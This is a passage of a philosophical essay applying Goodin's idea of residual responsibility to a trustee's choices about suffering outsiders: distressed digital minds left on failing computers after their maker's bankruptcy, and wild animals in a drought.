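Now suppose nobody is mistreating the digital minds, but the company that made them has gone bankrupt. They are in constant distress on failing computers, and no one is responsible for them. If Goodin's residual responsibility extends to digital minds, the trustee must choose C, because it is the only plan that helps them and it still leaves people 50 better off than they are now. If a fourth plan ended the distress and left people better off than C does, the trustee could choose that one.

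It is less clear what the trustee should do if the outsiders are wild animals in a drought. They may be suffering as badly, and they have no protector either. But Williams thought there was something "altogether crazy" about trying to prevent the suffering that animals cause one another, and many people would say the same about droughts. Goodin's duties are duties to people, so his argument does not settle whether anyone owes wild animals help. The case for helping is stronger if the trustee caused the drought by sending their river to the new power stations.
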